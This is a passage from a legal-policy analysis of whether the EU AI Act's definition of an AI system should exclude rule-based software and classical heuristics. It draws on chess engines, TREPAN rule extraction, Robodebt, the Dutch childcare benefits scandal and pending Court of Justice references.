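The second program's scores came from data, so its developer can't safely rely on paragraph 48 and would need a broad reading of paragraph 42 instead. ICCL's argument about decision-making is a good reason to doubt that reading.

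Even the old Stockfish evaluation is hard to classify. Its developers described it as "handcrafted by experts, tested and tuned" on their testing system, which plays thousands of games between versions of the engine. If a person proposed each value and used the games only to check it, the evaluation seems to be at Level 0, because Poretschkin and Naeven assign that level to bands that people chose with the help of statistical tables. If an algorithm set some of the values, the evaluation is at Level 1. The Chess Programming Wiki lists Stockfish's tuning method among the automated ones, which suggests that at least part of the evaluation is at Level 1.

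In paragraph 42, the Commission also excludes some heuristics that do learn, including machine learning models that speed up optimisation by providing "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". The chess engine Stockfish's developers trained their first networks on scores from searching ahead to a moderate depth, so a lawyer could call these networks learned shortcuts for a longer search. The argument would probably fail, because the networks change which moves the engine plays and made it much stronger, whereas paragraph 42 concerns shortcuts that maintain performance.

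It is more plausible for a delivery planner that has learned which swaps of stops to try first and finds the same routes faster. Paragraph 42 would exclude the planner from the definition if it had learned its search strategy, and paragraph 48 would exclude it if a programmer had written that strategy. The early medical expert system, which learned nothing from data, would still be inside the definition.

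## The objection that harm should decide, not programming technique

Suppose two employers screen job applicants with software. The first uses a model that has learned from old staff records to deduct ten points for a year's gap in employment. The second uses a program in which a manager entered the same deduction by hand. Both reject the same parents returning from leave, but only the first employer clearly has a high-risk AI system. Even consistent guidelines could produce this difference in legal treatment, which several civil society organisations think the law should not allow.

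### The civil society case

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works to protect civic freedoms, made this argument in its December 2024 reply to the European AI Office's questionnaire. It proposed a presumption that the Act covers all algorithmic and predictive systems, with the burden of proof on anyone seeking an exemption. It also wanted a system's outputs and effects to count for more than its technical features. ECNL defined inference as drawing conclusions by "any valid reasoning method", including the logical rules of an expert system, a definition that would also cover a minimax program.

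AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* summarises a joint statement that followed in January 2025. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and ECNL, and numbered 27 organisations and experts according to EDRi's *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights*. They asked the Commission to explicitly include comparatively "simple" systems in the definition, because a less complicated algorithm can do just as much damage.

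The signatories also wanted the ban on social scoring to cover existing practices in welfare and migration. One example was a Danish welfare system in which "unusual living arrangements" could count as a sign of risk. But the ban applies only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, so a welfare office that scored claimants with a hand-written points table might avoid both the ban and the high-risk duties.

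The signatories complained that the Commission's consultation had asked for examples of software to exclude but not for examples to include. The complaint is fair, and it is another reason not to give much weight to the number of respondents who wanted rule-based software left out.

The Act already takes account of harm through its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but only at a second step. The critics object to the first step, which excludes some software before anyone looks at its use. ECNL's presumption would nearly abolish that step. Every program is algorithmic, so a payroll spreadsheet would be an AI system until its owner proved otherwise. ECNL cited Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets conditions for limiting people's rights, but leaving a program out of the AI Act doesn't in itself limit anyone's rights. Recital 12 requires a distinction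 between AI and simpler traditional software, and the Commission could not reverse that in non-binding guidelines, so the presumption makes more sense as a proposal to legislators.

Giving more weight to outputs and effects wouldn't identify the harmful systems either. A weather app produces predictions and a chess program makes decisions.

There is also a case for treating learned systems differently. Nobody may be able to explain why a neural network rejected an applicant, whereas the manager's deduction is a single line that an auditor or a judge can find and question. But a readable rule protects people only if someone outside the organisation has access to it.

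### Turning a neural network into rules

Both ECNL and the joint statement's signatories feared that developers would convert AI systems into rule-based ones to escape the Act. As evidence, ECNL cited TREPAN, a method that the computer scientists Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s. It uses a trained neural network to produce a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer.

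TREPAN feeds examples to the network without looking inside it, records the answers, and finds the question that best separates the examples with different answers. It repeats this in each branch of the tree. Where a branch has too few real examples, TREPAN generates artificial ones and has the network label them. It stops when the tree reaches a set size or further questions no longer help.

The questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" A tree for a lender might therefore contain a rule to refuse a loan if at least two of the following are true:

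- the applicant earns less than €2,000 a month
- the applicant missed a payment in the past year
- the applicant has lived at the same address for less than a year.

A programmer could type that rule into ordinary software and delete the network. ECNL called the converted system "functionally equivalent", which is too strong. TREPAN approximates a network, and a tree small enough to read will usually disagree with the network in some cases. A lender might well accept those disagreements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems.

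The Commission has a good legal answer to this. If inference refers to the building phase, deleting the network doesn't exempt the rules, because they came from a network that learned from data. Recital 12 also requires, for the exclusion, that people alone define the rules, which didn't happen here. Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, which places decision trees at Level 3 out of 4, supports the same conclusion. TREPAN therefore doesn't prove that developers can convert AI into exempt software, at least if they are honest about how they made it.

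Proving where the rules came from is harder. Forty if-then rules look the same whether a person or an algorithm wrote them. An income threshold of €1,987.40 would suggest an algorithm, but a developer can round it to €2,000. Development records could show how the rules were produced, but the Act's detailed documentation duties apply to high-risk AI systems, so a developer who maintains that its software isn't AI will say it never had to keep such records.

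A developer could also put an analyst between the network and the rules. She might study the tree, conclude that missed payments matter more than income, and write a new rule in her own words. Her rule might count as human-made, like the bands that Poretschkin and Naeven chose by hand, but reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether she "solely" defined it.

Yew and colleagues describe a different tactic, which they call "reverse AI washing". The developer keeps the AI but wraps it in traditional software, for example by having a model prepare the data and hand-written rules make the final decision. The word "solely" should prevent most such attempts, though Yew and colleagues consider the boundary unclear enough to exploit. They cite the precedent of seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar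 qualities that fell outside the rules.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act. This isn't very reassuring, because they were writing in 2025 and the high-risk duties, which developers have most reason to avoid, still don't apply.

Even if authorities could trace every rule to its origin, the second employer's ten-point deduction would stay outside the definition because the manager wrote it.

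### Examples of harm

Both ECNL and the joint statement's signatories gave SyRI as their example of a simple system that did harm. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined personal data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. According to AlgorithmWatch, it "appeared simple and explainable" but had devastating consequences, especially for racialised people and those with a migrant background.

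The court record doesn't establish that SyRI was rule-based. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning or similar techniques. The court replied that it could not check this because the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, and that the legislation allowed such techniques. The judgment concerned the legislation, not losses to particular people. SyRI is therefore poor evidence about hand-written rules, though it is good evidence that secrecy can make any system impossible to challenge.

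In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded large repayments from them, with devastating consequences. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated in 2020, described the tax authority's risk model as self-learning, so it was not a fixed set of human-written rules. The regulator also found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. On the Commission's reading, such a model would probably already be an AI system.

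Part of the harm in that case did come from a fixed rule, but it was a legal rule that officials could have applied without a computer. For years the tax authority reclaimed a family's entire benefit if the parents could not show that they had paid all of their share of the childcare costs, which was often small.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a much clearer case. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence such as payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

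Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year without claiming benefits. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

- average income = 13 × A$1,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- apparent overpayment = 0.5 × (A$500 - A$100) = A$200 a fortnight
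- apparent debt = 13 × A$200 = A$2,600

Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly claimed debts of about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as unfair and unlawful.

People wrote Robodebt's whole calculation without any machine learning. If a European welfare agency used an AI system to reclaim benefits, the system would be on the Act's high-risk list. The same agency could run Robodebt's calculation without any of the high-risk duties, because recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined only by people.

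The objection is less useful against paragraph 48 in particular. Robodebt's division by 26 fits the exclusion for basic data processing much better than the one for classical heuristics, although using an average as a rough substitute for fortnightly figures that would have taken more work to collect sounds a little like a heuristic. None of these cases clearly involves a search through possible solutions, as the chess program and the hospital rota software do. The critics have shown that simple rules can do great harm, which counts against the recital as a whole, but they haven't produced a documented case in which a classical heuristic did so.

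### Protection under other laws

Software outside the AI Act is still subject to other law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever the programming technique, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act preserves it, with narrow exceptions. Article 22 gives people rights against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In its SCHUFA judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* summarises, the Court of Justice applied that article to a credit agency that supplied only a probability, because a bank's lending decision "draws strongly on" that probability. The same reasoning would apply to a score calculated from hand-written rules.

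Consumer law can also help. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 the Court held that national courts can strike down disproportionate termination fees in telecom contracts. Whether such a fee is unfair does not depend on how the company's software calculated it.

However, people usually invoke these laws after something has gone wrong, whereas the high-risk duties require developers to manage risks and provide for human oversight before they sell a system. Robodebt ran for about four years even though it was unlawful under ordinary Australian law from the start. In Europe, data protection law contains some preventive duties, such as impact assessments for risky processing, which narrow the gap but don't close it.

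The Commission also answers the objection in paragraph 63 of the guidelines, which says that most AI systems face no requirements under the Act anyway. Mistakenly excluding or including a system is therefore harmless in most cases. The exclusion matters mainly for software that would otherwise face a ban or high-risk duties, which is where the critics want protection. Paragraph 63 alone therefore supports the critics' position at least as much as the Commission's.

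A better defence of the exclusion is that high-risk areas contain a lot of simple software. Without it, a school that ranks applicants in a spreadsheet might need risk management and technical documentation for a formula that a parent could check in five minutes. Legislators could reasonably decide that the benefits don't justify this burden, although they would have to accept that an occasional harmful system like Robodebt would also be exempt.

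Linklaters doubts that the boundary matters much in practice. The firm describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep" and expects technology sophisticated enough for the highly regulated uses to "often clearly" be an AI system. This is plausible for facial recognition, which nobody does well with hand-written rules, but less so for benefits, school places or credit. In Poretschkin and Naeven's experiment, the scorecard with hand-chosen bands ranked borrowers almost as well as the automated one, and Robodebt's calculations needed only division. Linklaters gives no figures for how many regulated uses depend on simple software, so its prediction is hard to test.

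### Who can settle the question

Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer. National courts can request one by sending it questions, which is called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has sent two references that involve the AI Act, but it did not directly ask what an AI system is in either of them.

According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, Case C-806/24 began when a telecom company sued a customer over unpaid phone bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86(1) of the Act. That article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether the customer may know which algorithm calculates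 the invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code.

The Bulgarian court seems to assume that Article 86(1) could apply to billing software. A program that multiplies usage by a tariff and adds a termination fee looks like basic data processing, so the Court of Justice could use the case to explain the definition of an AI system. It could just as easily avoid the definition by answering that billing isn't on the high-risk list or that the article didn't yet apply.

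Case C-245/25 comes closer. In a dispute between two insurers, an expert prepared a report with software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The first of the ten questions is whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Because of the "or", the question, read literally, covers programs that produce results automatically without any AI, which might include a simulator built on hand-written equations of motion.

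But the Court could easily avoid this question too. The relevant entry on the high-risk list covers AI that assists a judicial authority. EU Law Radar notes that an expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the entry doesn't cover software used by an expert. It adds that the risks of bias and opacity may be much the same whoever runs the software.

Both cases were still pending in late May 2026, when Smith (2026) argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending in August. Covington's lawyers had expected a judgment in the telecom case by mid-2026, but neither case seems to have been decided.

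Legislators could have settled the matter when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they left Article 3(1) unchanged. One addition in the amending regulation nevertheless helps the critics of paragraph 48. The new Annex XIV lists codes for the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation", and machine learning has separate codes.

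The annex doesn't make every search program an AI system, because the code covers only systems that already meet the definition. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a search program must learn from data to qualify. So is the amended Article 10, which has a special rule for high-risk AI systems whose development involves no training of models. Both provisions are binding law, unlike the guidelines. An opponent is likely to cite them against a developer of rota software who relies on paragraph 48.

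The amended Act has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. It also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

In the meantime, the guidelines will probably shape enforcement, because the amended Act requires member states to take them into account when they set penalties and other enforcement measures. A dispute over whether a rota program must meet the high-risk duties is very unlikely to reach the Court of Justice before 2028. A dispute over social scoring could get there sooner, because the ban on it already applies.
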